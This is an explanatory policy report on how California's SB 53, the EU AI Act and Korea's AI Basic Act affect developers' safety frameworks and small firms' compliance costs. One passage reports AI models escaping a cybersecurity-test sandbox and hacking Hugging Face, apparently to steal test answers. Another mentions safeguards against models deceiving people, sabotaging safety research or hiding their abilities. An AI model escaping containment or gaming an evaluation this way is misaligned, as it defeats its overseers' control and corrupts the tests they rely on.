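| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | New document alongside its voluntary policy |
| xAI | Frontier AI framework, December 2025 | Replaced its risk management framework two days before the law took effect |
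| Microsoft | Revised framework, February 2026 | Discusses improvements at least every 12 months instead of every six |
| Meta | Revised framework, April 2026 | Many new commitments, but a "high" risk rating no longer rules out release |
| Google DeepMind | Revised framework, April 2026 | Strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | New document alongside its voluntary policy |

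Meta renamed its framework again in October, calling version 2.1 the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", according to the reference list of *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had not published new versions of their frameworks since the first.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53. The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system. Anthropic also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy. In its account of its voluntary commitments, it describes the policy as both an internal guidebook and a model for the industry.

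In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its existing Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond legal requirements. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's official SB 53 framework and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. Using one document for both sets of rules saves work, and a smaller developer subject to both could do the same.

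California can fine a large developer for breaking a promise in its official compliance framework, so the developer has a reason to include only promises it is sure to keep and leave more ambitious ones in a separate voluntary policy. One of Anthropic's revisions shows how this might affect safety work. Its voluntary policy used to set out plans for auditing its security program, including tests by leading outside experts. Zhu found that version 3.0 of the policy dropped these plans, while the compliance framework contains a shorter promise of regular testing and independent review. That promise is less demanding on paper, but California may be able to enforce it.

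Microsoft's revision is the clearest case of a rule changing a company's commitments, and it made them weaker. The company had promised to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. It changed this to at least every 12 months, and in its list of changes it described the reason as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU Code both require a review at least once a year. A legal minimum can become a company's target, even where the company had promised more. The loss may be small, since one discussion a year could be as useful as two hurried ones.

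### Did the promises get stronger?

Zhu also compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered who had to act, what the commitment covered, what triggered it, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (about 75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The companies also added 173 commitments.

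Google DeepMind and xAI have both made some of their safety commitments vaguer, which makes them easier to keep and harder for a regulator to enforce. Google DeepMind used to define one danger level partly by whether AI had doubled the pace of AI development compared with 2020–2024. A 2025 revision removed the figures and referred only to "historical rates". xAI had required its models to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. In June 2026 it replaced that limit with a general promise to judge whether risks were acceptable.

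Before SB 53 took effect, 78 percent of changes to commitments weakened them, compared with 72 percent afterwards, so the law coincided with at most a slight improvement. Companies did not become more open about the changes. Where a company published an account of its revision, Zhu checked whether a reader could tell from it that each commitment had changed, and in which direction. Before the law, 60 percent of changes failed this test, and after it, 67 percent did. Changes that weakened a commitment failed more often (70 percent) than those that strengthened one (52 percent).

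SB 53 requires a large developer to justify a material modification to its framework, but not to list every changed commitment. Zhu recommends requiring such a list. Anthropic already publishes copies of most revisions to its voluntary policy with every change marked, though it did not do so for its largest revision. Zhu found no published account of xAI's revisions, but does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, which does not define a material modification.

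These comparisons cannot isolate the law's effect. They cover seven developers, and the before-and-after figures for openness come from only eight pairs of versions. The EU's duties began five months before California's, and companies had months to revise their documents before each took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers had already added sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation and on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Claude models also did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu alone made the final decisions.

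The study measures what companies promise, not the tests or repairs they carry out. A company may weaken a commitment because it proved unworkable and use the time saved for better safety work, or it may keep a strong commitment and do the work badly.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI said in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards OpenAI announced included safety training, automated monitoring and controlled access to advanced capabilities.

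The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that these were not enough. It said that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place before release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides.

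OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

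The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the relevant documents were not ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the allegation has become public.

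Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law lets a company write and change its own safety plan, so long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly. The dispute shows that even this duty is hard to enforce, because the regulator may have to work out what the company meant by the plan and knows much less about the model than the company does.

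The case also gives companies a reason to be less cautious. OpenAI rated the model "High" without being certain, and that rating exposed it to the accusation. A developer that expects similar trouble may wait for stronger evidence before rating its next model "High". The case also gives small teams a reason to write short, precise plans and leave out safeguards they lack the resources to put in place.

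### Which incidents companies have to report

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face. The company had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to their test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. The law's reporting duty covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

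A state official confirmed at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders know about the incident because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI later let two research groups investigate, and they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack.

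In August 2026, after a hack that greatly embarrassed the company, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A year earlier, it had wanted the state to defer to federal or European rules. The hack may have done more to change its position than eight months under the law.

The state has few ways to learn what companies do apart from incident reports and the confidential summaries of internal-use risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Attorney General Bonta told Reuters (2026) in February that his office was building an AI accountability program. At the time, the office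 was investigating xAI over sexual images its chatbot had generated, a matter separate from SB 53.

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful. Lead writer Scott Singer and a group of policy researchers describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They call the law a critical first step, but want California to develop more people and organizations able to evaluate models, and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another now works at Anthropic.

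Singer and colleagues also list decisions California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. If the law covered more companies, a small developer might have to write its first framework, and guidance on the expected level of detail would help it judge how much of its safety staff's time to set aside.

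## What do small firms say in surveys?

Few small firms have had to comply with AI safety rules yet, so several organizations have surveyed them about what they expect from such rules, or how they think existing rules have affected their products. Most of these organizations also campaign to change the rules.

### What start-ups expected from a draft of the AI Act

appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, carried out an early survey while the AI Act was still a draft. appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) covers 113 start-ups and other AI developers in six EU countries, who answered in October and November 2022, and 15 venture capital firms. National AI associations helped to distribute it. Every answer about the Act's effects was a forecast.

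Each start-up judged which risk class its main product would fall into. appliedAI concluded that 33 to 50 percent of the products could count as high-risk, whereas the European Commission had assumed 5 to 15 percent. But founders who expected heavy duties had more reason to answer, so the sample may contain a larger share of high-risk products than the market does. Some founders also knew little about the draft. appliedAI describes 65 percent as having "familiarized themselves" with it, but the question was only "Have you heard about the AI Act before?" A 2026 classification covers a larger sample of 628 German start-ups.

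The way appliedAI asked about cost may have influenced the answers. The Commission had estimated that a company of 50 people without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and have one high-risk product assessed. A company that already had a system would pay €159,000 to €202,000. appliedAI printed both ranges just before it asked start-ups for their own estimates. Of the 63 that answered, half gave figures between about €160,000 and €330,000, and nearly a fifth expected to pay more. appliedAI's slides present this as confirmation of the Commission's figures, but people who guess a number tend to stay close to one they have just read, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One French start-up with four people replied that it could not estimate the cost.

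appliedAI's summary states that 16 percent of the start-ups would consider stopping AI development or moving it out of the EU, while the main text gives about 12 percent. Both figures could be right, because respondents could choose several answers and the 113 start-ups chose 142 in total. Eighteen such answers would be 16 percent of the start-ups but 13 percent of the answers. Either way, they show what about 18 founders thought of a draft, and nobody has reported how many of them later left.

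About half of the respondents predicted that the obligations would slow their own company's development work, and about 16 percent expected a positive effect. The summary reports the first result as a belief that the Act would slow AI innovation in Europe. A founder who thought the costs and benefits would balance had no suitable answer, because the "neutral" option described the costs as outweighing the benefits.

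The start-ups also rated data governance and risk management as the hardest high-risk requirements to meet, and thought they could manage record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation. This is some evidence that paperwork is not the main obstacle for small firms. The duties they found hardest are among those most likely to make a product safer, although vague wording can also make a duty seem hard.

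One health start-up, which was developing a system to warn intensive care staff of dangerous rises in brain pressure, told appliedAI that it was seriously considering giving up high-risk work. Certification under existing medical device law would already cost it €300,000 to €400,000, and it could not estimate what the AI Act would add. Switching to creative software would remove the risk of the alarm failing, along with any chance of it saving patients. The founder also feared that explaining the Act to hospitals would leave less time to develop the technology, though this concern was about product development in general, not safety testing specifically.

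The 15 investors were more pessimistic than the start-ups. About 11 of the investors (73 percent) expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. This helps explain why founders might worry about funding, but the investors were not judging whether products would become safer.

### Launch delays and downgraded features

By 2025 some of the AI Act's duties applied, so researchers could ask firms about effects as well as expectations. ACT | The App Association's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) covers 557 technology companies with up to 250 staff and less than $35 million in revenue, and its *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) covers another 516 in the United States. ACT, the trade association that had called the high-risk duties disproportionate, commissioned both surveys from the research firm TechnoMetrica, which used online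 panels. Respondents to the EU and U.K. survey answered between 26 August and 7 September 2025.

Among European developers, 14 percent reported that regulation had significantly delayed their products, 45 percent reported that it had somewhat delayed them, and 38 percent reported no delay. In the United States, 44 percent of developers also blamed regulation for delays, according to ACT's summary, even though the country had no general federal AI law. The Americans must have had other rules in mind, and some of the Europeans probably did too. The gap of about 15 percentage points between the two groups is therefore a better guide to the extra delay in Europe than the 59 percent of Europeans who reported a delay. But ACT blames the EU's privacy and competition laws as well as the AI Act, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI safety rules.

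Of the European developers surveyed, 35 percent said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU requirements, and 60 percent said they had not. ACT's summary reports the 35 percent but omits the 60 percent and several other results that fit poorly with its case for lighter rules. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) includes both figures.

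| Answer from EU and UK firms | Share | In ACT's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation delayed their products (developers) | 59% | Yes, as 58% |
| Removed or downgraded features (developers) | 35% | Yes |
| Did not have to do so (developers) | 60% | No |
| Expect regulation to speed up the adoption of AI | 61% | No |
| Think more rules would strengthen innovation | 59% | No |
| Very or somewhat confident that they could comply | 82% | No |

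ACT's press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, reports that 76 percent of respondents say regulation "at least moderately" affects their adoption of AI. In the full results, 52 percent of AI users reported a moderate or greater effect. The total reaches 76 percent only if it includes the 24 percent who reported a slight effect.

ACT also announced that delays cost the average European firm $109,000 to $375,000 a year. It calculated most of this from assumptions. To estimate the savings that firms lose while waiting for new AI tools, it multiplied a typical firm's yearly operating expenses of $1.75 million by the length of the delay, the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that face delays, and two assumptions about how far the savings depend on the delayed tools. ACT left out the size of the savings, which had a median of 8.9 percent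 in its own survey. Including it would reduce the estimated loss from a 12-month delay from $313,000 to about $28,000.

These errors all make regulation look more expensive. The survey still has some value, because ACT published the full results, including those that weaken its argument, and anyone can check its summary against them.

### What a downgraded feature means for safety

Removing a feature is a loss to the firm that built it, but whether the public also loses depends on what the feature did and why the firm removed it. ACT asked which areas the changes affected. Of the developers who had made changes, 63 percent chose data handling and 61 percent chose safety checks. About half of the 557 firms develop AI, and the percentages cover only those that had made changes, so they probably describe only about 100 companies.

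It is unclear what those companies meant by "safety checks". A firm might have added checks, cut them back, or removed a feature after a check revealed a problem. Jones reported that developers changed features "largely due to data handling and safety checks", but ACT's results do not show whether the checks caused the changes.

Suppose the company that ranks CVs adds a score for gaps in a person's career. A test shows that the score pushes mothers down the list, so the company removes the score. Customers lose a feature they liked, but applicants get fairer treatment. The company would answer yes to ACT's question, and the rule would have worked as intended.

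Another firm might remove a similar score that works well because it cannot afford to document the data behind it. Its customers would lose something useful, and nobody would be safer. A third firm might stop testing its tool for ethnic bias because the test requires sensitive data and the firm fears breaking privacy law. That could make the tool more dangerous. All three firms could give ACT the same answers.

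The 60 percent of firms that kept their features are just as hard to interpret. Some may have found and repaired faults without removing anything, which would be the best outcome for firms and users. Others may have ignored their duties under EU law or had none. British firms made up 22 percent of the sample, and the AI Act applies to them only if they serve the EU market. The survey also came too early to show how firms behave under the high-risk duties.

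### Worries about differing state laws

In the United States, the largest survey is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025), for which Teneo Research surveyed 3,870 businesses with fewer than 250 staff online in June 2025. Sixty-five percent of owners agreed that they worried about "different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" exposing them to higher compliance and litigation costs outside their home state. That was 14 percentage points more than a year earlier.

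The statement combines three kinds of law, so an owner who worries only about privacy law would agree with it. It also concerns differences between states, so an owner who wanted one strict national safety law could agree too. The Chamber uses the result to argue for a national framework that overrides comprehensive state AI laws. CIO Dive (2025) introduced the survey as evidence of growing concern about "AI regulation", a description that leaves out privacy.

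Most of the businesses do not build AI. The sample includes restaurants, farms and construction firms, and only 8 percent of those that use AI rely mostly or entirely on tools they develop themselves. ACT's European sample is closer to the firms that safety rules would cover, but 44 percent of its firms mainly use AI and do not develop it. A café owner's fear of having to disclose a chatbot is a real concern, but it is not evidence of how developers test their products.

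The Chamber also asked what owners would do if governments required disclosure, risk assessments, explanations for customers and human oversight. Owners could answer that AI would become more expensive, that they would use fewer AI platforms, that they would use AI for fewer tasks, that they would be less likely to use it, or "none of these". An owner who expected the rules to make AI more trustworthy could choose only "none of these", which 6 percent chose.

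ACT, by contrast, let European firms answer that regulation would speed up adoption "by creating clarity and trust", and 61 percent chose that option. Its wording gives a reason to agree, which may have raised the figure. The two samples also differ in country and industry, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the questions. But survey design can matter a great deal, even for simpler facts. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites estimates of the share of firms using AI that range from about 9 percent (Census Bureau) to 72 percent (the consulting firm McKinsey).

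### Are small firms ready to comply?

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies, among other things, to tell users about generative AI and "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems. A few weeks earlier, Startup Alliance, which represents Korean start-ups, published a survey of 101 AI start-ups. According to The Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*, only 2 percent had made a plan and begun to prepare, 48.5 percent did not know the details and had not prepared, and 48.5 percent knew about the law but had not done enough to prepare.

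The Korea Times' *AI law set to be implemented next month amid biz concerns* (2025) cited the survey alongside a warning that some companies might have to change or suspend services suddenly. But 2 percent of 101 is two companies, and a company with no plan for the law may still have a safe product. The government had not yet settled the detailed rules, so a small team that waited for them may have avoided doing the work twice.

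The start-ups most often named certification of reliability and safety as the most restrictive part of the law (27.7 percent), followed by transparency about datasets (23.8 percent). The reason they gave most often for finding the provisions burdensome was unclear standards. Later evidence from the government supports that complaint, and it comes from companies asking how to comply rather than defending a position in a survey. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported that by September 2026, eight months after the law took effect, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries about the law, 212 of them about its transparency duties.

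Startup Alliance, the source of the 2 percent figure, had a position on AI regulation. It presented the figure at a National Assembly roundtable in January 2026, and in September it listed AI regulation among 12 start-up issues it wanted lawmakers to take up. No newer survey seems to have replaced the figure. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend a grace period on fines that ends in January 2027. 김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, cited the same 2 percent to show that start-ups shared the group's concern, although the survey was conducted before the law applied.

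Low readiness also appears in a survey by KVK, the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce, which suggests that funders' interests don't fully explain the finding. KVK is a public body that runs the country's business register and has less at stake than a lobby group. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* reports that half of Dutch entrepreneurs did not know the AI Act, 7 percent were well informed, and 2 to 3 percent were actively preparing. Among businesses with at least ten staff, 44 percent expected the Act to affect them, compared with 22 percent of smaller ones. Many of these businesses probably only use AI and have few duties, so some were right not to prepare. Others may have had duties without knowing it, and clear guidance would help them more than a delay.

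### Questions about safety work

None of these surveys covered how many hours a firm spent testing its product before and after a rule applied, or what the tests found. ACT came closest by asking European firms how much compliance would cost them each year. The most common answer, from 43 percent, was $5,000 to $25,000 or 50 to 200 staff hours. At 160 hours a month, 200 hours is 1.25 person-months, far less than the eight in the invented budget for a two-person safety team. But most of these firms would not have to meet the high-risk duties, and the answers do not separate testing for faults from writing documentation.

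In 2024, Japan's communications ministry asked companies how they analyze and manage AI risks (総務省, *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果*, 2024). It sent the survey through three industry associations and aimed for about 50 replies. The survey concerned voluntary guidelines, so it could not show the effect of a mandate, but it shows that governments can ask companies about their safety work and not only their opinions of a law.

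Three questions would measure what the existing surveys leave out:

1. In the last three months, how many staff hours did your company spend testing its AI product for faults that could harm people, repairing those faults, and writing documents for a regulator or auditor? Please give a separate figure for each.
2. In the same three months, how many such faults did you find before release, how many did you repair, and how many did you find only because a rule required the test?
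3. Think of the last feature you removed or restricted because of a rule. Did a test show that it was dangerous, did you lack the evidence or money to show that it was safe, or was there another reason? Which rule was it?

The answers to the first question would show whether documentation displaced testing. They would need context, since a growing firm may spend more hours on everything, and a firm that lets AI agents run its tests may spend fewer hours while testing more. The second question helps with this, although more faults could mean either better testing or a worse product. Researchers could check a sample of the answers against time records and lists of repaired faults. The third question would distinguish the CV company's unfair score from a useful feature that a firm dropped because it could not afford the paperwork.

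Researchers could add the first two questions to an existing survey and ask them again once a rule applies. *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* (Impink, Sako and Seamans, 2024), for example, reports on the sixth round of a survey of AI start-ups run by university researchers. For hiring tools, researchers would need the first answers before the EU's duties begin in December 2027.

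## How many small firms are covered, and what does compliance cost them?

The three American state laws cover almost no small firms, so the EU's high-risk duties matter most here. Most of the numbers on those duties come from two studies: a 2026 classification of German start-ups and a cost estimate that the European Commission ordered before it proposed the AI Act.

### About a quarter of German AI start-ups

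appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a study funded by the Bavarian government, sorted 628 start-ups into the AI Act's risk classes in four steps:

1. A language model searched the web for each company's products and described 2,451 uses of AI, about four per company.
2. Five language models classified each use, and the study took the majority answer. In a tie, it took the lower risk class.
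3. Two reviewers checked the answers and changed those they thought were wrong.
4. The study gave each company the class of its riskiest use.

The institute could classify 559 of the companies. Of these, 142 (25.4 percent) had a high-risk use and 270 (48.3 percent) were low-risk. The other 147 (26.3 percent) had only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. High-risk companies were most common in areas such as health, transport and human resources, so the invented company that ranks CVs is fairly typical of them.

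The institute left out 69 companies because their websites gave too little information or because the product's risk class depended on how customers used it. Software that analyzes batteries, for example, may be high-risk if it performs a safety function. The high-risk share of all 628 companies would be 22.6 percent if none of the 69 were high-risk and 33.6 percent if all of them were.

Those bounds don't allow for mistakes among the other 559. The reviewers moved 55 companies out of the high-risk class and none into it, but they saw the models' answers first, which may have influenced them. They also ignored an exemption in Article 6(3) for some listed uses that pose no significant risk. The July 2026 amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to ERTICO, the definition now excludes systems that serve only convenience, performance or general assistance. The institute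 had expected the amendment to change deadlines but not classes. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower, although a company can also leave a risky use off its website.

The sample consists of young companies with at least two full-time staff. They either applied to join the institute's list or were nominated, mostly by investors and technology companies. The sample has no upper limit on staff and excludes older software firms, so it is only a rough guide to small firms in general.

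The institute concluded that the high-risk share is well above the Commission's 2021 estimate of 5 to 15 percent. But the Commission estimated a share of AI applications, while the institute classified companies by their riskiest use. A company with four products counts as high-risk even if only one of them is. If each of the 142 high-risk companies had only one high-risk use, those would make up about 6 percent of the 2,451 uses, which is within the Commission's range. If those companies had the average number of uses and all of them were high-risk, the share would be about 23 percent. The company count is still more useful for judging how many small teams the law affects, because a single high-risk product is enough to require a quality management system.

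Investors did not seem to treat high-risk companies differently. Those companies had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €8.7 million for companies with transparency duties and €5.7 million for low-risk ones. A few very large investments raised all three averages, and the medians were €1.4 million to €2.4 million. The institute takes this similarity to mean that funding does not yet reflect compliance costs. It was very unlikely to, because the data date from July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force.

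### What a 50-person company would pay

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that a company of 50 people would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one high-risk product. They assumed that the company had no quality management system. Their fixed and variable costs give the following parts:

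| Part | Cost for 50 staff | When the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system and training staff | €60,900–120,900 | Once |
| Outside audit of that system | €24,400–48,800 | Once |
| Setting up an information security system | €22,500 | Once |
| Outside audit of the security system | €24,400 | Once |
| Writing documentation | €9,900–24,900 | Once, but mostly again for each new product |
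| Outside review of the product's documentation | €2,300–5,600 | Once per product |
| One full-time person to maintain the system | €62,400 | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | €9,000 | Every year |

The one-off costs come to €144,000 to €247,000, and the recurring costs to €71,400 a year. Over five years, the recurring costs would exceed the one-off costs. A second product would add only about €10,000 to €28,000 in one-off costs, because it could use the same management system.

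Most of these figures came from one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a company of 100 people launching a medical device. Six of the 11 people who gave written feedback at a workshop thought his figures were the most realistic. To adjust them for smaller companies, Renda and colleagues assumed that about half of the one-off costs would stay fixed and the rest would fall in proportion to staff. The recurring costs would not fall at all. Their formula gives these first-year costs:

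| Staff | Total | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 30 | €196,000–285,000 | €6,500–9,500 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

A company with ten employees would pay more than six times as much per employee as one with 100. That gap follows from the assumption about fixed costs, so it is not evidence that fixed costs are that high.

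In its 2022 survey, appliedAI told start-ups that a 50-person company would pay €193,000 to €330,050. The original study gives that range as the one-off cost for a 100-person company.

A 50-person company that already had a quality management system would pay €159,000 to €202,000. That range includes €62,400 for a full-time person, although Renda and colleagues wrote that such a company would already be paying this. Without it, the range is about €97,000 to €140,000.

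### How the final law changed the estimate

Renda and colleagues finished their study in April 2021, before the EU settled the law. They modeled the assessment on medical device rules, under which an outside organization called a notified body audits the company and reviews its documents. The final Act still requires outside assessment for some products, but makers of hiring tools assess their own. Without the outside audits and reviews, the formula puts the 30-person CV company's first-year cost at €143,000 to €208,000, instead of €196,000 to €285,000.

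Other parts of the estimate also look high for such a company. Renda and colleagues included a company-wide security system because they expected it to become best practice, but the Act requires security only for the high-risk product. It also does not require a full-time compliance post. The Act's reliefs for small firms should lower the cost further, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. ACT reports that notified bodies must now accept the simpler documentation.

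Some costs could be higher than the study assumed. It valued staff time at €32 an hour, which industry participants thought was too low. At €50 an hour, the full-time person would cost €97,500 a year. The estimate also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, and income lost if compliance delays a company's launch. It has no separate item for reporting serious incidents, which the final Act requires.

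### The 17 percent overhead

In a January 2026 Fortune commentary, James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt of the law firm Dentons argued that conflicting state laws were crushing American start-ups. They cited three figures in support, but none measures the cost of American AI laws.

The first is that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, which they attributed to "industry estimates". It almost certainly comes from a separate calculation by Renda and colleagues, who estimated the yearly cost of meeting five proposed requirements for a product that cost €170,000 to develop:

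| Requirement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total compliance cost is 17.2 percent of €170,000, or about €29,000, for a company that was doing none of the required work before the rule. Renda and colleagues expected the figure to fall to 11 percent by 2025, after allowing for what companies already did and what they would learn over time.

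The 17 percent figure had already caused confusion in Europe. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, objected that the report had applied the 17 percent to all AI spending, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems. The study's highest estimates for 2021 to 2025 do add up to €31 billion if the law covers every AI system and no company already does any of the required work. If companies already do some of it, the total is €2.4 billion if the law covers a tenth of systems and about €6 billion if it covers a quarter.

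CEPS had less reason to object to another of Mueller's figures, a cost of up to €400,000 for a small business. The original study gives €401,450 as the highest first-year cost for a company of 100 people with no quality management system. Mueller's figure is accurate as an upper limit but not typical of small firms.

The 17 percent figure can also understate the cost of compliance because it excludes the quality management system and the conformity assessment. For a 50-person company with one €170,000 product, these would cost more than the product.

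### The start-up that budgeted $10,000

Richardson and Tanenblatt's second figure is for PerceptIn, which made small self-driving vehicles. They wrote that the company budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI rules, but spent more than $344,000 per deployment project and later went out of business.

Both amounts appear in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023), a paper by PerceptIn's own chief operating officer and chief executive. The company budgeted $10,000 for a pilot in a European city, but the process eventually cost $200,000 and took 400 working days instead of 20. The $344,000 was the company's average compliance cost per deployment project, not the final bill for that pilot. The paper's other cases are from China, where the company spent $300,000 a year on a test site, and Japan, where it spent $500,000 on preparation and marketing to win officials'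 confidence.

The paper cannot show what American state AI laws cost, because it appeared before most of them existed and concerns permission to run vehicles, which can injure people in ways that most software cannot. The executives also had a reason to emphasize the burden, and outsiders cannot check their accounts. The commentary gives no evidence that compliance costs caused the company to close.

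The figure has since changed again. *State AI Laws Are Crushing Small Businesses*, a marketing page that recommends a way to comply, breaks the $344,000 down into legal fees in California, impact assessments in Colorado and other items. None of these items appears in the original paper. Including four quarterly audits at $15,000 each, they add up to $414,000 rather than $344,000.

PerceptIn's experience still shows how an unclear process can use up a small team's time. Officials in the European city asked for a plan to reduce the risks in 40 situations, and each answer from the company's engineers led to more questions. Some of that work may have made the vehicles safer. In China, the company used the same test site to check its vehicles and to persuade the regulator, so the two costs may have been hard to separate.

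Wu and Liu blamed the lack of a standard process and wanted an expert agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate AI. Their earlier article, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), warned that unregulated companies could put public safety at risk.

### The margin that falls from 13 percent to −7 percent

The third figure in the commentary also comes from Wu and Liu. Richardson and Tanenblatt credited it to "Harvard Kennedy School researchers", probably because the school's student journal, Kennedy School Review, published a version of the paper as *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*. The figure is a calculation about an invented company, though they presented it as a finding.

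That company has revenue of $2 million and a gross profit of $800,000. It pays $200,000 in fixed compliance costs, $100,000 in those that vary with revenue, and $240,000 in other expenses. This leaves $260,000, an operating margin of 13 percent. Wu and Liu then tripled the fixed compliance cost to $600,000, which turned the profit into a loss of $140,000 and lowered the margin to −7 percent. For a company with $20 million in revenue, the same increase reduced the margin from 22 to 20 percent.

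The arithmetic is right, but Wu and Liu chose the $400,000 increase themselves, and a rent increase of the same size would have had the same effect.

A more realistic calculation uses the estimates from Renda and colleagues. Suppose the CV company has €4 million in sales and also starts with a margin of 13 percent. It would pay €143,000 to €208,000 for its management system and documents, and €29,000 for the five requirements. Its margin would fall to between 7 and 9 percent in the first year, and would be nearly 11 percent in later years, when costs would be about €92,000. These are serious expenses, but the company would still make a profit. A start-up with no sales would have to pay from its investors' money.

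### Paying for safety and paying for proof

The effect on safety depends on what firms spend the money on. The estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 has no separate item for testing the product or improving its data. Most of it pays for procedures, documents, audits and a person to manage them. Some of this could still prevent harm, since a good procedure can get staff to fix a fault they would otherwise ignore, and an auditor may notice a weakness.

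About €21,000 of the €29,277, or 73 percent, pays for safety work on training data, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy, which includes attempts to break the system. The rest pays for records and information, some of which, such as clear instructions, can also prevent accidents.

In the CV company's first year, that €21,000 would be 9 to 12 percent of its total compliance cost. If the full-time person spent half the year looking for unfair rankings and other faults, the share would rise to between 22 and 30 percent in the first year and to 57 percent in later years, after the company had paid the set-up costs.

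The company would also have to decide whether to hire someone for the job or give it to one of its two safety staff. The cost in euros would look the same either way. A new hire would let both carry on with most of their own work, but giving the job to one of them would use half of the company's safety capacity, or 12 of its 24 person-months a year.

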